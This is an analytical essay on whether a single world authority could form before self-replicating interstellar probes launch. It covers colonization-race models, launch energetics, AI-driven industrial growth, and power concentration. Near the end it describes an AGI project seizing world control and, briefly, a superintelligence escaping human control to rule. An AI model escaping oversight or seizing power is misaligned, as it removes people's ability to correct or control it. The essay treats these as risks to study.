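# Can a Singleton Form Before the First Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes Launch?

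## What a singleton is and why the first launch might be a deadline

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. A world government could be a singleton, but so could several stranger arrangements.

Almost all the matter and energy our descendants could ever use lies beyond the solar system, and nobody owns it. Writers on space settlement call it the cosmic commons. Some of them expect rivals to waste much of it racing to claim it first, and think only a singleton could stop the race. A stronger view is that the singleton must exist before the first self-replicating probes leave the solar system, because nobody could govern those probes afterwards.

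A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from material at its destination and send them onward, so the sender has to build only the first generation. People also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician whose theory of self-replicating machines underlies the idea. Estimates collected in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) of how long such probes would take to fill the galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years. These estimates may assume too smooth an expansion. According to *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), probes would face survival hazards much as organisms do, and these would limit their spread.

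In 2020 such probes were still hypothetical. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) says a builder would need mining and manufacturing processes general enough to reproduce a wide range of parts, automation of the individual steps, and coordination of the supply chain. Transformative AI might provide these. The term means AI that can do most of the work of research and industry, and so speeds up technological and economic growth many times over. The same industry might build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light. The essay *how to make the future better* mentions a billionfold gain in energy over the sunlight that falls on Earth.

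### One agency at the top

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify who or what holds these powers. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) whose plans nobody could thwart. The most abstract example is a moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers. If enough agents adopt the code and can monitor and enforce it, the rest have a selfish reason to join.

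All of these can solve global coordination problems, but they may have little else in common. A singleton can contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and it might only enforce a few background conditions.

In his note, Bostrom points out that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach of Earth. Such a government could disarm every army on the planet and still stop being a singleton once a breakaway group settled near a neighbouring star. Many singletons could coexist in the universe, but only if they were too far apart to affect one another.

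Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely than not. He argues partly from history, since people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international institutions. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might continue this trend, although cryptography could work against centralised control. A catastrophe might also build support for global institutions, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton could also form if one agency gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or resources large enough to dominate everyone else, and used it to stop others from catching up.

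The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi counters that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. Bostrom's hypothesis also includes no date, so someone could accept all his reasons and still expect unification a thousand years after the first probe launches.

Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton would expose everyone to the same failure. When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and better-run neighbours give reformers an example. None of these correctives would exist under a bad singleton. Good surveillance might also make a singleton permanently stable, so creating one in haste carries its own risk.

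### Why a race might burn the commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson built the model behind the fear of a wasteful race. He pictures space as a desert with oases, such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first gets the oasis. He also assumes that colonists differ in how they behave, colonies act independently, and descendants resemble their ancestors.

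The argument then relies on selection. A colony that lingers, or spends its resources on something other than expansion, falls behind the frontier, and its descendants find the best oases taken. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier all descend from those who put the most into speed, even if most of the original settlers wanted something else.

Hanson expresses this with a growth factor for each generation:

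G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony has left for seeds after building its launching facility, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch to expect one survivor. If G were above 1 at the frontier, some lineage could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, still replace itself, and pull ahead to become the new frontier. The process stops only when G equals 1, so that on average one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony, however many were launched. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

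The model describes a frontier many generations out, with technology that has stopped improving. The first few probes would not necessarily behave this way. Others have relied heavily on the argument, but Hanson's own claim for it is modest. His later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, puts at least a 5 percent chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

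In the chapter, Hanson also describes a "crucial era" during which coordination could prevent the race. It begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. As long as the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can overrun deviant colonists with later, richer and more advanced expeditions. Once growth slows, a pursuer with the same technology and the same speed limit can no longer close the gap. When enough colonists of enough different kinds are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre stop working.

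So Hanson's deadline falls somewhat after the first launch, at the point where the home system can no longer overtake those who left early. How much later depends on the doubling time, the time a growing economy or stock of machines takes to double. Hanson estimates that the economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution and suggests, from earlier transitions, that the doubling time might fall to two weeks. Forty doublings, which multiply an economy about a trillion times, would take 600 years at the modern rate but only a year and a half at two weeks per doubling. Very fast growth would give the home system a great advantage over early leavers but also bring it to its physical limits sooner.

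Hanson's model suggests another reason for delay. In two versions of it, one with a constant death rate per unit of distance and one with a steady wave of settlement, colonists who want to win the race do better to stay home and build up capital until growth there has begun to slow. This result applies to the first launch only to the extent that the first settlers behave like frontier colonists, and Hanson says that risk aversion and changing technology need more attention at the start of the process. A faction that expected its rivals to crush it at home would also have a motive to leave that the model omits.

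### The reply from patience

Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, answered in 2012 that settlers with better uses for the stars need not lose to settlers who care only about speed, because they can copy the fast strategy. Their probes would spread as fast as possible, take what they can reach, and start building worthwhile lives only when no unclaimed territory remains.

Carrying this plan would add very little to a probe's load, since the probe already needs AI, star maps and a vast store of engineering knowledge. Suppose the extra instruction about what to do afterwards slows the probe by one part in a trillion. After the fast settlers have travelled ten billion light-years, the patient ones trail by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the gaps that chance would ordinarily produce along the way. Cosmic expansion puts all but a limited region out of reach, so the race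 ends before such a tiny handicap can matter, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Error-correcting codes could keep the instruction intact through many generations of copying.

Hanson's chapter concedes something close to this. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind to develop an oasis, and they could defend it against invaders because defence takes few resources. If Shulman is right, an uncoordinated race ends with the universe divided among the participants, with much less waste than the wildfire image suggests.

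But this reply holds only if patient settlers are at the frontier from early on and keep to their plan for billions of years, and if nobody has a weapon that can ruin a star system without needing to capture it. The reply weakens the case for a singleton but leaves a strong case for not being late.

### When competition decides

Assadi frames the question more generally, calling a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, and over thousands of years they displaced or absorbed nearly everyone else. A race through space in which agents live only to reproduce and claim more territory would be another example.

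Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent this. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among separate powers could do the same by agreement. Or defence could have so large an advantage over attack that a community could ignore its competitors in safety. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a lower bound:

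P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, must put the risk at one in eight or more. Assadi offers no estimate of his own. His point is that dismissing the risk takes great confidence in at least one of the safeguards. (The figure assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI; otherwise it has to come down.)

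A singleton in Bostrom's sense can be a world government, but it can also be a form of strong coordination, such as a stable alliance or a self-enforcing code. The main obstacle to coordination here is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them, so they could split the disputed resources 60-40. The weaker country still has reason to refuse, because its rival, strengthened by its larger share, might later try to take the rest.

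Defence is a different kind of safeguard, but in space it protects only star systems that someone already holds. Hanson also assumes that defence is easy, and he still predicts a wildfire of colonisation because his colonists compete for systems that nobody has reached. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if defenders have a strong advantage in star systems, the first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. That would reduce conflict after settlement but make the first departures more consequential.

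### The deadline argument

The argument for a deadline uses two terms. The "first launch" is the moment when the first self-replicating probe able to found a colony leaves the solar system. The "interval" is the time between the arrival of transformative AI and the first launch.

1. Someone will be able to launch a self-replicating probe soon after transformative AI arrives.
2. A launched probe is beyond recall: nobody can order it back, catch it, or beat it to its destination.
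3. Nobody at home can govern the distant colonies that the probe and its copies found.
4. So anyone who wants a single authority over the settlement of space must create it within the interval.

The plans, scenarios and proposals in the following sections test these premises one by one. Estimates of the interval differ widely. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) doubts that the launch is the point of no return, since faster ships could overtake a slow early mission.

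International law already covers interstellar missions, but it would be hard to enforce from home. Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies to interstellar space as it does to the Moon. States may not claim territory there, but they keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and must supervise their private companies. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so sending an order and receiving a reply would take over eight years. Haqq-Misra expects such delays to force some autonomy on any interstellar mission.

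In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) treats this as a technical problem. A singleton could give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, require the same of all descendants, and postpone wide settlement until it had the technology to make this reliable. The probes would then obey those laws without enforcement from home. But a country that shares the world with rivals can build loyalty only into its own probes. If Bostrom's remedy works, distance does not make a singleton futile, and a would-be singleton has another reason to take control before anyone launches.

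The argument also assumes that ungoverned colonies would do serious harm. Hanson's wildfire is one reason to think so, though Shulman's reply greatly weakens it. JordanStone adds that among millions of independent star systems, one may sooner or later release something that destroys the rest, such as hostile self-replicating machines, and patience at the frontier wouldn't protect against that. Some of the other catastrophes JordanStone lists may be physically impossible, but even without them, agreement gets harder with distance. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups settle independently, a humanity-wide ban on a dangerous weapon could be much harder to reach.

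Having a reason to want early unification doesn't make it likely. Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis, based on treaties on the seabed, Antarctica and the Moon, is that some or all major spacefaring states will oppose any new international body with jurisdiction over space. The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it is reluctant to give an international authority jurisdiction over seabed resources.

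## Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan and the length of the interval

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) works out how humanity could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy still within reach. The paper addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If humans could send probes between galaxies using known physics, so could aliens in millions of other galaxies, which makes their absence harder to explain.

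The launch date hardly matters for that argument. Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia", and they assume that people can automate any task they can perform. Their schedule starts once both technologies exist. Transformative AI would supply most of what the plan assumes, so the schedule gives a first estimate of how long the interval might be.

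Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilisation could go from acquiring the dangerous technologies to finishing its launches in as little as a few decades. But that estimate covers a campaign to reach millions or billions of galaxies, while the deadline argument is only about the first probe.

### Taking Mercury apart

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a Dyson swarm built with material from Mercury powers the launches. Mercury is close to the Sun and about 70 percent metal. If half of its 3.3 × 10^23 kg were made into reflectors covering a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, each square metre would have a mass of 3.9 kg, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, because the plan uses very thin reflective films, supported by stiffer struts, to focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

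Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in about eighty minutes, but a 20-terawatt supply, roughly what humanity uses today, would need almost three billion years. The swarm therefore has to supply the energy for its own construction. Machines on Mercury lay out one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine rock and throw it into space with long electromagnetic tracks called mass drivers. Factories turn the rock into collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

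Armstrong and Sandberg set the pace with these assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes to processing or is lost.
- Half the material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors in the right orbit.

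With these numbers, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material is removed in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small, expensive version of the mining operation today. They add that the details are "not all that important", because exponential growth would complete the work within a few cycles regardless. Their claim is reasonable for the efficiencies but not for the five-year delay.

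### Why a five-year lag is not a five-year doubling time

If the swarm doubled only once every five years, disassembling Mercury would take more than two centuries. Five years is the delay before a batch of mined material starts to produce power. The swarm's growth also depends on how many new collectors each existing one can supply the energy to build in that time, which is hundreds so close to the Sun.

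Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. One square kilometre of collectors therefore sends back about 3 gigawatts, and the tenth that goes to lifting removes 33 kg of rock per second, or about a billion kilograms a year. Half of this makes roughly 134 square kilometres of new collectors. Once growth has become smooth, its yearly rate s satisfies

s = 134 × e^(−5s)

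The exponential term is needed because the collectors that switch on today came from the much smaller swarm of five years ago. The solution is s ≈ 0.98, which corresponds to a doubling time of eight and a half months.

In the equation, the lag affects the doubling time more than the yield of each collector does. Halving the yield lengthens the doubling time only to about nine and a half months. Cutting the lag from five years to one shortens the doubling time to a little over two months and the whole schedule to about a decade. AI that could build and place collectors quickly would therefore shorten the schedule more than better solar cells would.

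A simpler way to think about the schedule is to count doublings. Suppose a project starts with 10^9 kg of machines, a million tonnes. Mercury is 3.3 × 10^14 times heavier, which is about 48 doublings. At one doubling a month, the machines could process the planet in four years, and at one a year they would need 48. The size of the initial investment matters much less: starting with a thousand times fewer machines adds only ten doublings. (The same arithmetic gives whoever starts first a lead that keeps growing in absolute terms.)

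### Heat and scarce materials

Exponential growth eventually reaches a limit, and on Mercury that limit might be heat. Armstrong and Sandberg mention heat only as a concern about cooling the planet's core, and suggest that the machines might use that heat for power.

Waste heat looks like a large problem for this plan. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, processing and losses use about 80 megajoules for every kilogram that leaves Mercury, and half the planet leaves in the final doubling, which takes eight and a half months. If the machines released all this heat at the surface, each square metre would have to radiate about eight billion watts, more than a hundred times what a square metre of the Sun's surface gives off. Processing the rock in orbit would spread the heat out. The departing rock could also carry some away, but a kilogram of rock heated by a thousand degrees absorbs only about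 one megajoule. The project would probably have to slow down near the end or build only part of the swarm. Asteroids would shed heat more easily because they have more surface for their mass, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass.

Growth on Earth hits a heat limit much earlier. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that waste heat caps the size of the world economy even after greenhouse emissions stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Humanity now produces about 0.01 percent as much energy as that sunlight, so it would reach this point after about twelve doublings. Solar panels add less heat than fusion, but by then they would be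 running out of surface, so an industry that keeps doubling would have to move into space.

Scarce elements are less of a barrier. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that even if uranium makes up only one part in a hundred million of Mercury, the planet has about 20 tonnes of it for each probe in their most numerous fleet. They accept that some other elements might have to come from elsewhere.

On Earth, shortages would begin sooner. The physicist Damon Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) that solar panels designed for very fast growth would use up current reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, two or three doublings above today's world supply. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts. But seawater contains iodine, and Binder expects that panels without caesium are possible. Such shortages would force engineers to change designs, which would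 take time, but they wouldn't stop growth for good.

### The probes and the six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which copies itself on arrival, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rocket and other equipment. They give the replicator a mass of 30 grams. They model it on the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Memory is no obstacle, since at the density of DNA a few grams could hold all the world's data as of about 2010.

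The acorn shows that small replicators can exist, but it grows in soil, with air and water. A probe would have to start on a bare asteroid, with tools that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980. The two masses differ by a factor of about 17 million.

Rockets are a poor way to reach such speeds because they have to carry their fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead use fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which use magnets to pull a projectile forward, or lasers and particle beams, which push it from behind. They assume that half the energy supplied ends up in the probe.

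Nobody is waiting at the destination with a machine to slow the probe down, so it has to bring its brakes along. For a rocket the relation is

m₀ / m₁ = exp( artanh(v/c) / k )

Here m₀ is the mass with fuel, m₁ the mass that remains after braking, v the speed to lose, and k the effective exhaust speed of the fuel as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg put k at 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. Because k appears in an exponent, weaker fuels require far more mass. Stopping 30 grams from 0.5c requires a probe of 80 grams with antimatter, 20 kilograms with fusion or 31 tonnes with fission. From 0.8c, the fission probe would weigh 32 million tonnes.

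Dust is the other danger. At 0.99c, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore plan on 40 probes per galaxy at the fastest speed, so that one should arrive, and two per galaxy at slower speeds. Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, and they concede that launching directly from the Sun to the whole universe may be unfeasible without staging points farther out. A first probe to a nearby star travels a much shorter distance, so dust threatens the full plan more than a first launch.

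The table gives the full fleet for each kind of brake. The last two columns show how long a complete swarm would have to run to power all the launches.

| Brakes | Probe mass (30 g replicator) | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Swarm time, 30 g replicator | Swarm time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 0.5c | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
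| Fusion | 15 t | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six-hour figure in the paper's title is for the fusion fleet. The probes without brakes rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the most distant galaxies.

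This way of spreading also weakens the argument for Hanson's wildfire, which needs selection to act over many generations of colonists. If the home system launches directly at every galaxy, and each arrival then launches at every star around it, two or three generations of replicators settle almost everything. Armstrong and Sandberg infer that such an expansion would be easier to control from the centre and less prone to waste resources. If they are right, whoever designs the first fleet decides much of what follows, so being in charge at the first launch becomes more valuable.

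### What a single first probe needs

One probe requires far less energy than a fleet. The kinetic energy of a mass m is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

One kilogram moving at 0.5c has about 1.4 × 10^16 joules of kinetic energy, which a 20-terawatt world energy supply delivers in about 12 minutes. At 0.99c, supplying the energy would take 7.6 hours. Both times would double if the launcher wasted half its energy.

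A one-kilogram probe with no way to slow down would fly past its target, so the energy estimate must include the mass needed for braking. Launching at 0.5c takes about four hours of world energy use for the 20-kilogram fusion probe and about nine months for the 35-tonne fission probe. Both amounts are large for a single project today but would be small for an economy that had doubled a few times.

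A heavy replicator would take far more energy to launch. Freitas's weighs 500 tonnes, and a fusion rocket able to stop it from 0.5c would weigh about 340,000 tonnes at launch. The rocket's kinetic energy would equal more than 7,000 years of present world energy supply. If that supply doubled fourteen times, the launch would take about a year's output, including launcher losses. The energy industry would still have only about three billionths of the power of a full swarm. At 0.1c, the same replicator would need a rocket of only 1,600 tonnes and about fourteen months of present supply, but it would take over forty years to reach the nearest star, and a faster rival might overtake it.

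So energy is not the obstacle, and the first launch could come decades before anyone completes a swarm. What is harder is the hardware.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe's braking rocket is 95 percent fuel, which leaves the 20-kilogram fusion probe about one kilogram for its reactor, tanks and engine. Their fission rocket has to convert fuel at 90 percent of the theoretical maximum efficiency, which they describe as perhaps the least conservative part of the design. Halving that efficiency would raise the probe's mass from 31 tonnes to roughly 10,000 tonnes. A magnetic sail, which brakes against the magnetic field of the target galaxy, would avoid most of this fuel if it worked at these speeds, but Armstrong and Sandberg exclude such sails from their calculations as too exotic.

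The launcher would also be hard to build. A coilgun that accelerates a probe at a constant rate a needs a barrel of length (γ − 1)c²/a. At a hundred thousand times Earth's gravity, reaching 0.5c takes a barrel about 14 million kilometres long, some 36 times the distance to the Moon. Even a one-kilogram probe would draw four times the world's present power for the roughly three minutes it spends in the barrel. A laser needs no barrel and can accelerate the probe more slowly, but it has to keep its beam on a small, rapidly receding target. Either machine probably requires a substantial industry in space, though nothing close to a swarm.

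A small group might not need to wait for a government to build all this. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that as a civilisation's energy supply grows, groups within it that want to settle space or escape come closer to being able to launch on their own.

### Whether anyone can build the replicator

The remaining obstacle is the replicator itself. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is the most optimistic about it in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). His group has made progress on motors and electronics, which are among the hardest parts for a machine to make for itself. It has 3D-printed electric motors, which he thinks a machine could eventually make from materials found in every star system, and has identified a way to print neural network circuits from a similar range of materials.

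Ellery also reviews the payload of Freitas's design, which he puts at 450 tonnes. It is a robotic factory with excavators, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, a warehouse and machines to repair the rest. He argues that modern methods could simplify it. A 3D printer does some of both the fabrication and the assembly, and a factory that makes parts only when it needs them doesn't need the warehouse. Freitas's probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly, but Ellery suggests that copying would take a few years at most.

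"Imminent" still seems too strong. A self-replicating probe would have to mine an asteroid and turn it into a complete working copy of itself, with no supplies from home, which takes more than a printed motor and a route to printed circuits. Later writers disagree about how soon humans could build one. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) places large self-replicating probes "within immediate human capacities", while Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) expects humans to be able to build them in a century or two, perhaps sooner. One reader replied there that nobody knows whether a real device could survive the journey and keep copying itself without accumulating errors.

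Ellery suggests that probes could limit copying errors by carrying several copies of their program and using error-correcting codes. He calculates that 24 generations would be enough to fill the galaxy, so the copies need not stay accurate forever. Whether the probes would survive is harder to determine by calculation.

A cautious builder would want to watch a replicator copy itself on an asteroid before sending one to another star, though a reckless builder could skip this test. If a copy takes a few years to make, one full test adds a few years to the interval, and a failed test adds more. AI could shorten this by designing a faster replicator or by running many tests in parallel, but it would still have to wait for a replicator to finish copying itself.

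### How fast research and industry could grow

If replicators are a century away at the present pace of research, the interval depends on how much AI speeds that research up. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large and sustained speed-up a technology explosion. They model it with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The model uses a λ of 0.75, because parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and a β of 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. With these values, a century of progress at the present rate fits into a decade if research effort grows about 600-fold over those ten years.

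They expect much more than that, even in their conservative scenario, where computing power for training AI stops growing. In that scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, and the model yields more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs experiments, laboratories and time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could plan each experiment far more carefully and replace some with simulations. They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for the rest, and they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. This is an average across fields, and mathematics could advance much faster than mining robotics. A self-replicating probe relies heavily on the slower fields, so a century of progress on it might take more than ten years.

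MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to follow. Today more machines are of limited use without more workers, but if AI and robots can do nearly all the work, factories can build more factories. In one of their examples, automated factories take two years to reproduce and three quarters of them work on new factories, which gives a doubling time of about two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot replaces human labour worth $250,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months. They think peak doubling times could fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week under ideal conditions. Growth would be slower at first, because humans have to help build the first capable robots.

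In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder uses data on the real economy instead of such examples. He takes US government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, adds the robots and computers needed to replace all workers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. With today's production methods and factories running at emergency levels, output would double in about ten and a half months. Worse ores and construction delays would slow this only moderately. If people consumed a sizable share of the output, doubling would take closer to two years. The present US economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow this fast, and Binder finds that shifting the balance would take several years.

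These figures assume no new technology, so they are low for a world going through a technology explosion. When Binder allows for better technology, he finds that a solar energy system built for speed could double in ten days to a month. This limit applies only to the energy sector. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be slower because their supply chains are longer, and readers of his first part raised the same worry about chips. One reader also calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as we produce today would cost more than the entire economy, which matters because electronics use gold.

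In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for even faster growth, with weekly doublings. When Davidson and Rose Hadshar took days or weeks as the upper limit on speed in *The industrial explosion*, a commenter objected that a superintelligence should be able to beat evolution. Perhaps it could, but biology is evidence only that fast replication is possible. Binder notes that algae can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Annual doubling has much better support than weekly doubling because the estimate is based on existing industrial processes.

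### When the interval starts

Most forecasts of AI progress are about something slightly different from transformative AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast in February 2025 put the arrival of general AI in mid-2030. To count, a system would have to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests, including a robotics test. That forecast is now almost two years old. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves thought AI would probably match the total research effort of humans within two decades, and possibly well within one.

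Neither milestone guarantees robots that can run mines and factories, so transformative AI might come a few years later than either. A start in the early 2030s seems reasonable, with the 2040s as a late case. A later start would give governments more years to prepare but wouldn't change the length of the interval. If AI arrives in 2032 and the interval lasts fifteen years, the first probe leaves in 2047.

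The intervals below are rough judgements based on the arithmetic in this section, and no source gives them in this form. The middle case needs the fewest extreme assumptions. It allows several years for industry to change over, followed by up to fourteen annual doublings, enough to launch even a 500-tonne replicator at 0.5c. The first probe then leaves decades before the swarm is complete.

| Interval | Replicator and brakes | Growth of industry | Time to process Mercury from 10^9 kg of machines | Most doubtful assumption |
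|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 2 to 5 years | Grams to kilograms, with a magnetic sail or a tiny fusion rocket; little testing | Doubles every month or faster, after a brief start | 4 years or less, if heat allows | Factories and experiments keep up with AI |
| Middle: 10 to 20 years | Up to hundreds of tonnes, with a fusion rocket; a century of research in about a decade | Doubles about once a year, after several years of transition | About 48 years | Research on replicators speeds up as much as research in general |
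| Long: 50 years or more | Hundreds of tonnes, and several failed designs before one works | Doubles every two years or more slowly | About a century or more | AI leaves the main engineering bottlenecks in place for decades |

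## One country or company outgrows or overpowers the rest

The most direct way for a singleton to form before the first launch would be for whoever builds superintelligence first to take over the world. This developer would need a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to seize control with better weapons, hacking or persuasion. It could instead use that advantage to grow its economy so much faster than everyone else's that other countries lose their influence without a war. Seizing control might take months. Outgrowing other countries takes anything from a year to several decades, depending on how much the growth rates differ, so it is less likely to produce a singleton before the first launch.

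### When the first developer becomes the government

Will MacAskill's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could seize power. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The project would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. The board would then control the AI and, by default, every later system the project builds.

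If AI then speeds up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion, AGI soon leads to superintelligence and the board gains abilities that nobody else can match. MacAskill suggests that the project might automate over 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might also take the resources of space and keep others out. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it wanted to. Until it did, the project would be a world government in practice.

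MacAskill gives no probability for this outcome. He calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" and argues that the leading project gains more power if the explosion is faster, lasts longer and depends less on outsiders. He thinks nobody can currently rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. That possibility is a good reason to prepare for a takeover, but he doesn't predict one.

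A private company is the least likely to get this far. Its government starts with much more force, can monitor its work, and can take it over or threaten to. A government's own project has no higher authority over it, but rival countries could demand a copy of the AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure.

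MacAskill thinks the prospect of a takeover strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies that governs the project for a fixed term. The members would write a permanent constitution later, with help from AI. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, also began with temporary rules. If the first launch comes soon, the temporary government would have to control launches itself, because the permanent one might not be in place in time.

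The board might also lose control of its own AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence that escapes human control might end up ruling. Such an AI would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition and could still prevent a race to settle space, but few people who want unification have this outcome in mind.

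### How a lead in output grows

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a leader could dominate without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates, and two countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AI could change this. Once output can buy more AI and robots, which then produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. He models this with the equation

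Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Suppose two blocs follow this equation with the same k and don't trade with each other. If the larger one starts at r times the size of the smaller, then once the larger has grown M-fold, the ratio between them is

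R = 1 + (r − 1) × M

A bloc with 60 percent of world output starts with r = 1.5. After four doublings it is nine times the size of the rest, and after eight it has over 99 percent of world output. A bloc that starts with 51 percent needs nearly eight doublings to reach nine to one and just over eleven to reach 99 percent. So even a bloc with a small majority can end up with nearly all of world output if growth keeps speeding up for long enough.

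The equation can't hold forever, because it gives infinite output after a finite time. If the growth rate instead levels off at some maximum, the leader reaches that maximum first and keeps pulling away until the others reach it too.

Because of trade, the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so in the model a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

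Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly produce more than half of world output if it leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (The ratio of American output to everyone else's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since a share that is already a quarter can't itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

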